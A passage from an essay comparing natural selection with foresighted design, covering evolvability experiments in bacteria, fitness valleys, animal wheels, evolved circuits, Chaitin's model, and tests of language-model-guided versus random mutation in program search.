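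Michael Lynch, a geneticist, and the biologists Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy have raised doubts of this kind. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) summarizes the sceptics' case. A mutation that raises evolvability is likely to be neutral or harmful at first, so chance or selection eliminates it. Competition between lineages could in principle favor it, but the sceptics think the necessary conditions are rare, a view that goes back to George Williams in 1966.

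On this view, much evolvability is a by-product. Muscles and nerves that grow to fit a limb help every embryo cope with the ordinary accidents of growth, and selection could favor them for that reason alone. Kirschner and Gerhart concede much of this. They suggest that selection for robust, flexible development may have brought evolvability along with it, though they think selection may also have favored evolvability specifically in lineages that repeatedly branched into many species. Kirschner told Sridhar that population geneticists typically found the paper "beside the point" rather than wrong. Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether evolvability is itself an adaptation.

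Evolvability speeds up evolution equally whether it is a by-product or was selected for that purpose, but its origin affects whether the search keeps improving. If it is a by-product, it rises when something else happens to favor it and declines when nothing does, as it did in Parter's circuits once the task stopped changing.

### Two experiments with bacteria

In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived a sample frozen at generation 500 from one population of the long-running *E. coli* experiment. The sample contained several competing lineages, and the researchers knew which would eventually win. They compared two clones from the eventual winners with two from the eventual losers and found that the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit. Had that deficit persisted, the eventual winners would have died out in about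 350 generations.

The winners might just have been lucky. To check, the team started ten populations from each of the four clones and let all forty evolve for 883 generations. By then the winners' descendants were on average about 2.1% fitter than the losers', though not in every pairing. After the first helpful mutation on each side, the winners' descendants would still have been about 4.5% behind, so their advantage took several mutations to appear.

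Two genes explain part of the difference. The losers had a mutation in *topA*, which affects how DNA coils. It helped them at the time, but it also removed most or all of the benefit of later mutations in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others. In the original strain, a *spoT* mutation raised fitness by about 9%. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in six of the twenty replays from winners and in none of the twenty from losers. The winners did not have a higher mutation rate.

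Selection between lineages can therefore depend on how each lineage is able to adapt next. But here the losers had lost a way to adapt that the winners kept. The winners had not gained a better way to search, since *spoT* mutations were about as beneficial to them as to their ancestor. The outcome also required the lineages to stay separate for hundreds of generations. In a sexual species, recombination could have moved a *spoT* mutation into individuals without the losers' version of *topA*.

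Barnett and colleagues designed an experiment that selected for evolvability much more directly. Their bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, has two types: one makes cellulose and lives in a mat on the surface of the broth, and the other makes no cellulose. They kept four populations, each with eight lineages in separate glass vials. Every lineage repeatedly had six days to evolve from the mat-forming type to the other, then three days to evolve back. They started each round from a single colony, so a lineage could switch only through a new mutation. If it failed, it went extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place.

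One of the four populations died out. In two others, the lineage that took over had damaged DNA repair and mutated 300 to 350 times faster throughout its genome. The fourth kept its normal overall rate, but a seven-letter stretch in one regulatory gene began to duplicate, much as in a contingency locus. Extra copies made further copying errors there more likely, and in the bacteria with the most copies, such mutations occurred in the gene at about 10,000 times the original rate. Mutations of this kind were associated with a fall in extinctions from 26% to 10% of lineages per switch.

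The repeat arose after the gene had collected 24 other mutations. Each had helped the cells make the switch required at the time, so none had to spread because of a future benefit. Some increased the gene's activity, eventually 30-fold, which made the DNA more likely to slip. Competition between lineages then favored those that had become better able to switch.

In a follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the repeat, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and required a switch every day. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those failed the next day. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average and up to sixteen.

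To the researchers' surprise, when a switch from the mat-forming type came from the repeat, 21% of bacterial lineages picked up another mutation at the same time, compared with 6% for other switches. Some of these mutations improved fitness, probably because cells that switched early had time to adapt in other ways.

Barnett and colleagues call their setup "contrived" because they strictly enforced selection on lineages, which is probably rare in nature. They think the closest natural case is a microbe that repeatedly has to escape a host's immune system. The result supports the claim that selection can build evolvability, but under conditions that few organisms such as mice or oaks are likely to meet.

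### Biased by the past, and still blind

In a press release, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology presented the experiment as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. Paul Rainey was more careful in a comment published in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), saying that mechanisms that only seem to confer foresight can emerge "without violating the principles of evolution". His wording fits the evidence better. Bacteria with many copies of the repeat switched so often that their colonies grew visible patches of the other type even on an ordinary agar plate, where the experiment did not require a switch. If the researchers had required a third form, the repeat would not have directly helped produce it.

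Variation can therefore be both biased and blind. Past selection makes some mutations more likely, or makes their effects more often useful, which helps when the future resembles the past. But unlike a designer, it does not direct changes at the problem the organism faces now.

The measured gains are also small next to the claims for design. Woods's winners went from 6.3% behind to 2.1% ahead over 883 generations. Parter's circuits adapted about twelve times faster on familiar tasks. Barnett's factor of 10,000 is much larger, but it applies to mutation rate, which only partly determines how long selection takes.

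The mouse from the previous section shows roughly how much a higher mutation rate can speed up evolution. In a population of 100,000, a particular helpful mutation took about 17,000 generations to appear in a copy that would spread, and another 768 to spread. If the mutation rate were 10,000 times higher, the wait would shrink to about two generations, but the spread would still take most of the 768, so the whole process would be more than twenty times faster. In a population of 100 million, where the wait was already only 17 generations, the same increase would less than double the speed. Something similar seems to have happened in Barnett's vials, which held so many cells that extreme mutation rates were often unnecessary.

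A twelvefold improvement would cut the lead of Yudkowsky's programmer over a fast-dividing bacterium from about ten thousand times to about 800, and the lead over an animal with a human generation time from more than four billion times to more than 300 million. Larger improvements are possible. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found that changing tasks could dramatically speed up simulated evolution in some cases, and they said in an interview by Fullias, *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution*, that the speedup was greater for harder tasks. Nobody has shown how far this speedup extends beyond small circuits and simple molecules.

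Evolvability may still have sped up natural selection enormously over billions of years. If so, measured rates of evolution in living species already include the benefit, so adding it again would count it twice. It matters more for calculations such as Yudkowsky's, which assume a fixed number of separate mutations. Correcting them would require measuring how many mutations a flexible way of growing saves in a real lineage. Ogbunugafor (2023) points out in *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation* that biologists do not yet agree on what "evolvability" means, which makes it hard to measure.

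## Designs that stepwise selection seldom reaches

A higher mutation rate shortens the wait for a helpful mutation only if one is possible. Selection keeps a variant because its carriers leave more offspring now. If each possible mutation would make a lineage worse on its own, the lineage stays as it is, even if two of them together would make it much better. Biologists call this stopping point a local peak and the worse forms around it a fitness valley.

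Watson's grazing animal would do better if it were taller, but it is stuck at its current height if longer forelegs and longer hind legs require separate mutations and either one alone makes it clumsy.

### A change that needs two mutations

Suppose either mutation alone reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1%, while both together increase it by 3%. Each mutation appears once in 100 million births, the copying error rate Yudkowsky uses. Selection removes lines with only one mutation, but slowly, because their disadvantage is just 1%, and mutation keeps starting new ones. The two processes balance when about two animals in a million carry one of the mutations.

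One in 100 million of those animals' young acquires the missing mutation, or one in 50 trillion births across the whole population. That animal's line then has the usual 6% chance of surviving. The average wait in generations is therefore about *d*/(4*Nu*²*s*), where *d* is the disadvantage of having only one mutation, *s* the advantage of having both, *N* the population size and *u* the mutation rate.

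| Population | Average wait at one error in 100 million | Average wait at one error in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.3 billion generations | 83 million |
| 1 million | 830 million | 8.3 million |
| 100 million | 8.3 million | 83,000 |
| 10 billion | 83,000 | 830 |

A population ten times larger would cut the wait for the pair to a tenth, and a mutation rate ten times higher would cut it to a hundredth, because the pair needs two mutations. In a population of 100,000, a single helpful mutation takes about 17,000 generations to appear in a copy that will spread. The pair takes half a million times as long, which is nearly three billion years for mice with three generations a year. If the change needed three mutations and every intermediate form were harmful, the wait would be more than half a million times longer again.

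These figures are for one particular pair of mutations. If ten thousand different pairs would work, the wait in the smallest population falls to 830,000 generations. But the formula assumes the two mutations stay together. If they sit on different chromosomes, mating separates them in about half the offspring, and a 3% advantage cannot make up for that.

Very small populations can acquire the two mutations one at a time. In a herd of 100, chance can outweigh a 1% disadvantage, so the clumsy mutation sometimes spreads to every animal, and the other can then arise in any of them. By the same kind of calculation, this takes roughly 200 million generations, about a fortieth as long as in the population of 100,000. A population of 1,000 would take about 830 billion generations, because it is too large for the clumsy mutation to spread easily by chance and too small to produce many carriers in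 which the other could arise.

### Why animals have no wheels

Yudkowsky's example of a design that selection hardly ever finds is the freely rotating wheel, which he says evolution has invented only three times. *Rotary Nanomotors in the Rear View Mirror* (Manson, 2022) supports that number as a minimum, stating that rotating molecular machines evolved independently at least three times. One is ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel molecule. Another is the motor that spins the flagellum, the corkscrew tail with which many bacteria swim. Archaea, which are microbes but not bacteria, swim with a similar-looking propeller called the archaellum, and *Biological rotary nanomotors* (Manson, Nan and colleagues, 2022) describes its evolutionary history as completely independent.

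All of these are too small to see. No animal rolls on wheels or swims with a propeller, and biologists disagree about whether selection failed to produce wheels or whether animals would not have benefited from them.

In a 1996 newspaper article quoted in Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that evolution may be unable to reach the wheel, even though the design is obvious to an engineer. An eye can begin as a patch of light-sensitive cells and improve by small, useful steps, but a partly formed wheel that cannot yet turn has no use.

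The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould stressed a different obstacle in his 1981 essay *Kingdoms Without Wheels*. A wheel has to turn freely, so no blood vessel or nerve can cross from the body into it. A bacterium can have a rotating flagellum because molecules drift across the gap. But as Science Musings (1993) explains Gould's reasoning, drift depends on surface area, while the need for nutrients depends on volume. A living wheel ten times as wide has a hundred times the surface and a thousand times the volume to feed.

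Jared Diamond, a physiologist, did not think the need for blood and nerves could fully explain why animals lack wheels. In a 1983 commentary in *Nature*, excerpted at length in *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* by the Usenet user alpines (1983), he pointed out that claws, hair and scales work without either, so an animal could in principle grow a dead wheel. Some clams and snails come surprisingly close. Their cells secrete a rod in the stomach that helps them digest food, and tiny beating hairs turn it.

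Diamond drew on a paper that the anatomist Michael LaBarbera had published that year, which examined why animals *should not* evolve wheels rather than why they could not. Diamond imagined a rat with retractable roller skates. The skates would sink in soft ground and stop at small steps, and the rat would have to keep them retracted in most vegetation. A person on a bicycle uses a fifth of the energy of a person walking, but rolling resistance on ordinary soil is five to eight times what it is on concrete, which would cancel much of that advantage. The sea has no such obstacles, but a flexible tail converts power to thrust more efficiently there than a ship's propeller. Diamond concluded that animals lack the wheel because "they are better off without it".

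History supports him, because people who had wheels gave them up. According to Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, the historian Richard Bulliet found that wheels disappeared from the Middle East between about 200 and 500 AD and did not return to most of the region until after 1800. Camels were stronger than oxen and ate desert plants for free, so they moved goods more cheaply. Since the traders already had carts, a fitness valley can't explain why they stopped using them.

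Still, some natural ground is hard and flat. LaBarbera argued that organisms have evolved to roll wherever rolling is practical. One example in Science Musings is a small crustacean on the sandy beaches of Panama, whose legs are too short for walking on land. When waves strand it, it somersaults backwards, rolling on its own curled body for nearly half of each turn. Its lack of an axle fits Dawkins's valley, but could equally mean that an animal stranded now and then doesn't need anything better.

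The microscopic motors are also relevant to the valley. Live Science argues that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all, but Freethought Blogs' *eppur si muove* (2008) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the axle off part of ATP synthase, one of these motors, and the remainder still spun in the right direction. A partial wheel can therefore do something, at least at that scale, but the experiment doesn't show that a partial axle would help an animal the size of a rat.

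LaBarbera and Diamond seem to have the better case for most animals. A fitness valley may well separate animals from the wheel, but wheels would rarely have helped them much. The absence of wheels mostly reflects a lack of roads, so it is a poor measure of how much of the design space selection can reach.

### Inherited layouts

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which connects the brain to the voice box, is a clearer example because the better design, a direct route, is obvious. In mammals, its left branch goes down the neck into the chest, loops under the aorta, and runs back up. In a giraffe, the detour is several meters long.

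In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route past an artery to the gills. As the descendants of fish evolved necks and the heart moved further from the head, the artery moved with the heart and stretched the nerve. Each extra centimeter did very little harm. A direct route would have required the embryo to form the nerve on the other side of the artery, a change that slightly shortening the old route could not produce.

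In well under one person in a hundred, the right laryngeal nerve runs straight to the voice box, but an artery is then nearly always misplaced and can press on the gullet. A designer would move both the nerve and the artery. It is unclear how much the nerve's usual detour harms a giraffe, and the harm may be so small that selection against it has always been weak.

Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They criticized biologists who break an animal into separate traits and explain each as the best solution to some problem. In their view, ancestry, development and architecture constrain whole body plans so tightly that the constraints may explain more than selection does.

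The French biologist François Jacob had offered a friendlier description two years earlier, in the essay *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). He compared evolution to a tinkerer, who has no particular product in mind and uses whatever is lying around. An engineer, by contrast, works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job. Jacob's examples include the lung, which he traced to a pouch in the gullet of freshwater fish that swallowed air. He also expected tinkerers with different materials to solve the same problem differently, as the several kinds of eye found in animals suggest.

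### Ways across a valley

Natural selection, like Jacob's tinkerer, is limited by old parts but can do a lot with them. A fitness valley that seems uncrossable if a structure always had its present function may disappear if earlier forms had another. In *How Did the Archaellum Get Its Rotation?*, Ortega and Beeby (2022) place the archaellum in a large family of filaments that other microbes use to stick to surfaces or secrete proteins. Its ancestor did not rotate. They write that how it began to rotate remains "frustratingly elusive", so the useful intermediate steps are inferred from its relatives and have not been reconstructed.

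Experiments can test some of these family relationships. Manson (2024), in *A very versatile molecular machine*, discusses work by Ridone and Baker, who joined pieces of the flagellar motor to pieces of a related motor that helps move material through a bacterium's outer membrane. Only one of their 14 hybrids let *E. coli* swim, and three small changes elsewhere in the protein improved that hybrid. The result suggests that one ancestral motor later took on both tasks, but the 13 failures show that exchanging parts is not easy, even between related motors.

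In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky points out that a chain of genes added one at a time can produce machinery that breaks if any piece is removed, even though each gene helped when it was added.

Other routes require no helpful steps. Many changes to a gene are neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness, so a population can drift through them. In the 1990s, Peter Schuster and colleagues found in computer models that huge numbers of RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and that many of them are linked by single-letter changes. A population can move through these linked sequences, keeping the working shape, until it is one mutation away from something new.

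In the two-mutation example, if having only one of the leg mutations did not reduce fitness, the wait in a population of 100,000 would fall from 8.3 billion generations to roughly 20 million. That is about 400 times shorter, but still more than a thousand times longer than the wait for a single helpful mutation.

Drift may also build complexity directly. Sandwalk (2015), a biochemistry blog, discusses constructive neutral evolution, a theory from Ford Doolittle, Michael Gray and others. In this theory, one molecule happens to compensate for defects in another, so the defects accumulate harmlessly until the cell needs both molecules. Proposed examples include the spliceosome, the large molecular machine that cuts unneeded stretches out of RNA copies of genes. The theory explains how designs can become more complicated mainly without selection, but not how they become better.

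Populations also cross real fitness valleys. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that populations of self-copying computer programs had evolved a complex logic operation, and that some mutations that were harmful when they appeared had served as stepping stones to it. In bacteria, large populations help. *The Watch and the Ribosome* gives the example of bacteria that evolved an enzyme for digesting nylon. The mutation was very unlikely in any one cell but a realistic prospect among so many, and even a bad enzyme was better than none.

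That required only one lucky step, and crossing a valley requires at least two. Bacteria also copy each letter of DNA roughly a hundred times more accurately than assumed in the table, so the wait for a pair is ten thousand times longer. A population of ten billion bacteria would then need about 830 million generations to find the bacterial equivalent of the leg pair, or nearly 50,000 years at one division every half hour. Among a million such populations, the first would find it after about 17 days on average. The same valley can therefore briefly delay a common microbe and permanently block a large mammal.

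### Designs that engineers had not found

Engineers get stuck too, because the habits and rules that make their work easier to understand also exclude many designs that would work. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which a computer repeated random variation and selection on an engineering problem.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used this method to design a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip that software can rewire. A computer generated 50 random wirings for a small corner of the chip, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best, adding random changes. After about 5,000 generations, which took two or three weeks, he had a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

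An engineer would normally have given such a circuit a clock to measure time against, but Thompson's had none, and it used only part of the hundred cells available. A few cells had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. It apparently relied on physical effects in the silicon that digital designers deliberately avoid. Thompson had not selected for portability, and this reliance made the circuit fragile. It worked less well on another part of the same chip, and it worked only within the range of temperatures at which it had evolved.

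NASA flew a similar design in 2006 on Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. The mission needed a small antenna with an unusual radiation pattern, so Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues used a program that grew branching, bent wires, simulated how each would transmit, and varied the best. The winning design looks like a badly bent paper clip and unlike any standard antenna. When a change in the planned orbit altered the requirements, the team repeated the process and had a new design within about a month.

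Neither case is strictly natural selection, because people chose the goals, wrote the tests and decided which changes the program could make. But neither search involved predicting what a change would do before testing it, so a search without foresight can reach designs that experts have missed. The two cases provide little evidence about whether the same method could have reached everything that engineers build.

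Living things also do some things that engineers cannot yet reproduce. A bacterium takes in sugar and a few salts and makes another bacterium, including its rotary motors, in as little as twenty minutes. A 3D printer can make many of its own plastic parts, but people still have to supply the motors and chips and assemble it. When Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, they had to put the genome into an existing cell, which supplied all the machinery for reading it.

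It is odd to credit selection with self-reproduction, though, because selection cannot start without it. The first thing that copied itself must have arisen by chemistry and chance. Over the following billions of years, selection added accuracy, speed and a body to do the copying, and it had to add them to a lineage that never stopped reproducing.

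## What foresight adds to a search

Adrian Thompson's search for a tone-detecting circuit tested up to 250,000 wirings without predicting how any of them would behave. A designer who can predict what a change will do can skip many such tests.

Yudkowsky's essay on the Read the Sequences website lists five things that human designers do and natural selection does not: they design parts to work with others they will add later, change interdependent parts together, learn from single cases, locate the source of a problem, and choose which changes are worth trying. He puts no numbers on these abilities and admits that he cannot fully explain how a programmer manages them. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much each one helps.

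### Five ways to save trials

Suppose a machine needs two parts, each with 1,000 possible versions, and does nothing unless both are right. A blind search has to find the one pair in a million that works. A designer who has planned ahead knows what the first part must do, so he can test it alone, keep it, and then look for the second. That takes at most 2,000 tests. With ten parts, he needs at most 10,000 tests, while a blind search could need up to 10³⁰. Selection couldn't test and keep the grazing animal's two leg mutations one at a time in this way.

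Changing connected parts together helps when each change alone would do harm. If a programmer renames a variable that appears in four places, the program crashes until all four match. The programmer can change all four in one attempt, while a random editor that got each place right once in 100 attempts would get all four right together once in 100 million.

Learning from a single case saves repetition. A mutation with a 3% advantage has to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy spreads, whereas an engineer who watches one beam crack and understands why doesn't need to repeat the failure to learn from it.

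Locating a fault first leaves fewer changes to try. If one line in a 1,000-line program is wrong, a programmer can check the intermediate result halfway through, learn which half contains the mistake, and repeat the process on that half. This finds the line in ten checks. If one in 100 possible replacements fixes it, the repair takes at most about 110 tests in total. Picking both the line and the replacement at random would take about 100,000.

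A designer can start with the changes that seem most likely to work. If one of 1,000 possible changes works and the designer ranks it in the top ten, finding it takes at most ten tests, compared with an average of about 500 when the changes are tried in random order.

These savings overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. A programmer who has found the faulty line has already ruled out most of the changes he might have tried. All the savings also depend on knowledge. Halving the program to find the fault works only if the programmer knows what the intermediate result should be.

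### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) came closest to a formal result on how much foresight helps. Chaitin was a founder of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

His organism is a computer program that prints one whole number and stops, and a larger number means higher fitness. The model has one organism at a time rather than a population. A mutation is also a program, which reads the current organism and writes a new one. Mutations are chosen at random, and each extra bit of length makes a mutation half as likely, so simple ones are common. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one. Each mutation tried counts as one step.

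Printing a large number with a short program takes ingenuity. A program that spells out a number digit by digit is about as long as the number itself, but a program that calculates 9 to the power of 9 to the power of 9 needs only a few symbols. The Busy Beaver number for *N* is the largest number that a program of at most *N* bits can print. Chaitin asked how many steps an organism needs to reach that number.

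Exhaustive search ignores the current organism. Some mutation about *N* bits long writes out the best *N*-bit program, and it comes up about once in 2^*N* steps, so each extra bit doubles the wait.

The ideal designer uses a number called Ω (omega), the probability that a program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first *N* bits of Ω could find the Busy Beaver number by running all programs side by side and adding up the probabilities of those that stop. Once the total matches those *N* bits, any program of *N* bits or fewer that is still running will never stop, because stopping would push the total above Ω. The Busy Beaver number is then the largest number that the programs of *N* bits or fewer have printed.

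Each of the designer's organisms contains an underestimate of Ω, which the designer tries to raise by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Suppose Ω were 0.7. Adding 1/2 to zero gives 0.5, which is still below Ω, so the organism prints a larger number than before and survives. Adding 1/4 gives 0.75, which is too high. That organism never reaches the total it needs, so it prints nothing and the old one stays. Adding 1/8 gives 0.625, then adding 1/16 gives 0.6875, and both organisms survive. Each step settles one bit of Ω, so *N* bits take about *N* steps.

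In the third search, the same mutations come up at random among all the others. The mutation that adds 1/2^*k* can be a short program because it only has to specify *k*, so it comes up roughly once in *k* steps. The search needs the first of these mutations, then the second, and so on up to the *N*th. Any that come up out of order do no harm, so the waits add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + … + *N*, or about *N*²/2. The exact bound is somewhat higher because the mutations are slightly rarer. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives it as *N*² times the square of log *N*, which is between *N*² and *N*³ when *N* is large.

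Leaving out constants and logarithms, the three searches compare as follows:

| Bits to gain (*N*) | Ideal designer | Cumulative random mutation | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 steps | 100 steps | about 1,000 steps |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | about 10³⁰¹ |

At 100 bits, the designer is 100 times faster than cumulative random mutation, which is itself about 10²⁶ times faster than exhaustive search. In this model, keeping what works saves far more steps than planning does, and natural selection also keeps what works. The designer's lead grows with the size of the problem, but Chaitin proved only that random mutation needs *no more* than about *N*² steps. He lists proving that random mutation cannot be as fast as the designer as an open problem, so the lead might be smaller than the table suggests.

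Nobody could build Chaitin's fitness test, because comparing two organisms requires knowing whether the new one will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program. Waiting doesn't settle it, since a program that is still running after a year might print an enormous number the next day. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. According to *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017), no system with computable rules can achieve the open-ended evolution of Chaitin's model, at least under that paper's definition of open-ended evolution.

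The designer depends on the oracle too. No computer can work out the bits of Ω, because one that could would also be able to work out which programs stop. The designer learns that adding 1/4 is too much by trying it and getting the oracle's answer. His contribution is knowing that Ω is the number to aim for and what order to ask the questions in. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) explicitly describes the designer as someone assumed to know the structure of Ω. Even with that knowledge, he gains only one bit per question, and Chaitin notes that no other set of questions could do better.

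The random search also gets more help than natural selection does. To add 1/4, a mutation has to run the organism, work out which estimate of Ω its number corresponds to, and write a new program. A copying error in DNA does none of this. In an earlier version of the model, where mutations only changed, added or deleted bits, Chaitin could not show that random evolution accumulates anything. The newer version also needs a second oracle to weed out mutations that never finish, and he calls this use of an oracle "questionable". He describes the theory as a sketch of a possible direction.

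Chaitin had no way to test the idea, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018), though the computer scientist Hector Zenil and others have since tried to revive it. The model is most useful as a warning against comparing design with exhaustive search, because almost any process that accumulates improvements looks impressive by that standard.

### Random and informed changes, side by side

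Experimenters can compare the two kinds of variation directly by letting a language model propose the changes. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by changing them at random and keeping the better ones. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random changes with edits from a language model trained on changes programmers had made to real code. The model had 300 million parameters, which was small even for 2022.

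Their test used a short function that adds four bits and returns 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The researchers added up to five bugs. The first four each gave one variable the wrong name, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two when it took the remainder. Each method had one mutation to fix all the bugs, and the researchers repeated the trial many times. They restricted the random method to swapping one element for another, which gave it the best chance against these bugs, and tuned its mutation rate by hand.

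The random method's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. One would expect an exponential fall if the chances of repairing each bug multiply. A mutation with a 1 in 20 chance of repairing each bug would repair all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. The language model could repair all five at once. Its success rate barely changed over the first four bugs, which were all of one type, and dropped only with the fifth. On a second task, a quadratic formula with two wrong signs, the second bug sharply reduced the random method's success rate but did not affect the language model's.

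This is good evidence for one ability on Yudkowsky's list, changing interdependent parts together. It is weaker evidence about whole searches, because neither method could keep a partial repair and build on it. The language model could read a comment describing what the function should do and the instruction "Fixed bugs", while the random method could use neither. The test also compares the methods by number of attempts, although an attempt by a language model takes far more computing than swapping two symbols.

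Later comparisons are less one-sided, though language-model mutations still did better in *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that searches for formulas to fit data. Replacing them with standard random mutations made the formulas less accurate in a test of five runs on two data sets.

In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a genetic programming system that uses only random mutation, and found no overall winner on 25 programming tasks. On each task, they ran the genetic programming system 100 times and queried GPT-4o 100 times with each type of prompt. When GPT-4o received both a description and examples, the two methods together solved 23 tasks, but each solved several that the other could not. A GPT-4o query gave one answer, while a genetic programming run could test up to 1.2 million programs, so GPT-4o needed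 far fewer trials on the tasks it solved. This advantage depended on the description. In an earlier study by the same group, both methods had only examples of inputs and outputs, and random mutation solved more tasks. GPT-4o did well mainly on problems that are common online.

A test at IBM shows how the choice of score can change the result. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for codes that protect data in quantum computers from errors. A good code stores a lot of data and has a high distance, meaning that it takes many errors to corrupt the data undetected. On a score that counted only storage, random mutation reached 1,037 after 14,000 candidates, and the language model reached 704 after 213,000. But all the codes behind random mutation's score had a distance of two or less, too low to correct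 even one error, while some of the language model's codes had a distance of six or more.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The budgets were very different, and the language model received feedback about distance while the random method did not. That feedback was unreliable, because the program that estimated distance overstated it by a factor of up to twelve.

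In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) did give every method the same budget, $20 per problem, but all the methods used a language model. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code. The first method repeatedly asked the model for new programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts may not mean much. Still, an elaborate selection process seems to add little once the proposals are well informed.

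Human knowledge added more. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached the best result it was known for in all three runs. With minimal hints, it did so in one of three. On another problem, every method improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, a change no search method had made itself. With that change, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

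### When the designer's model is wrong

Foresight can save trials only if the designer's picture of the problem is right. In the example with 1,000 possible changes, a designer whose top ten contains the answer needs five or six tests on average. If the list contains the answer only half the time, and he works through the remaining changes when it doesn't, the average rises to about 255. Foresight then only halves the number of tests, even if the answer is always near the top of the list when it is there. If he tests only the changes on the list, he fails half the time.

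Language models can get stuck on a short list of this kind. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change, with no selection. They counted the different structures, ignoring details such as whether the program turned left or right. A typical chain of changes visited about ten, compared with about 143 when the changes were random. Many chains ended up switching between a few versions.

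The result varied a lot with the model and the wording of the request. A request for "exploratory modifications" produced about as many structures as random mutation did, and one reasoning model produced more. The programs were also written in a tiny artificial language, and selection might get a search out of such loops. Even so, the experiment shows a drawback of informed variation. A model that mostly proposes familiar programs wastes fewer trials on nonsense but is also less likely to try something strange that works, such as Thompson's clockless circuit.

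A designer can also correctly predict what will raise a test score and still miss the goal. In the IBM search, the early edit that raised the score most, by 40%, turned a feature of the best code so far into a general strategy. It led to a family of codes that mathematicians already knew, and the members of that family that store the most data give little protection against errors.

Yudkowsky's programmer has an unusually good model of his problem. Every instruction in a programming language has a defined effect, so he can reason through many of his hundred parts before running any of them. Orgel and Spiegelman had no comparable model of the RNA they evolved in the test tube. Comparisons that use software to represent design are therefore likely to overstate how much foresight helps in other fields.

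Designers can improve a poor model by testing, but the tests take time. In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used their language model to evolve simulated walking robots, a kind of design it had never seen in training. Its edits became much better after they trained it further on the changes that had survived a first series of runs. The runs they report for the model before this further training took about a million tests each.

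## Whether human invention is itself blind trial and selection

A designer can skip tests only because he already knows something, and the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that such knowledge comes from trial and error. He thought people learn anything new by producing variants blindly and keeping the ones that work, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes him calling it fundamental "to all genuine increases in knowledge". If Campbell was right, design and natural selection have more in common than Vinge or Yudkowsky suggests.

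### What Campbell meant by "blind"

Campbell called a search blind if the searcher did not know beforehand where the answer lay, even if the search was systematic rather than random. Someone looking for a lost ring might search a field strip by strip and still be searching blindly, with no idea which strip holds the ring. Anyone who already knew the answer would not be discovering it, and *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) quotes Campbell as writing that real gains come from "going beyond the limits of foresight".

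Put that way, the thesis is nearly true by definition, and *Without Miracles* concedes that it may be a tautology. The riskier part is the word "all", because people do have some foresight. Engineers calculate and doctors diagnose, so Campbell had to explain where that foresight comes from.

### Foresight as stored discovery

Donald Campbell argued that foresight is made of earlier blind discoveries. Principia Cybernetica Web lists this among the basic ideas of his theory, under the name "vicarious selector". A person crossing a dark room finds the table by walking into it. With the light on, he can avoid it by sight, or by memory if he knows the room well. But his memory comes from earlier looks and bumps, and his eyes are a product of natural selection.

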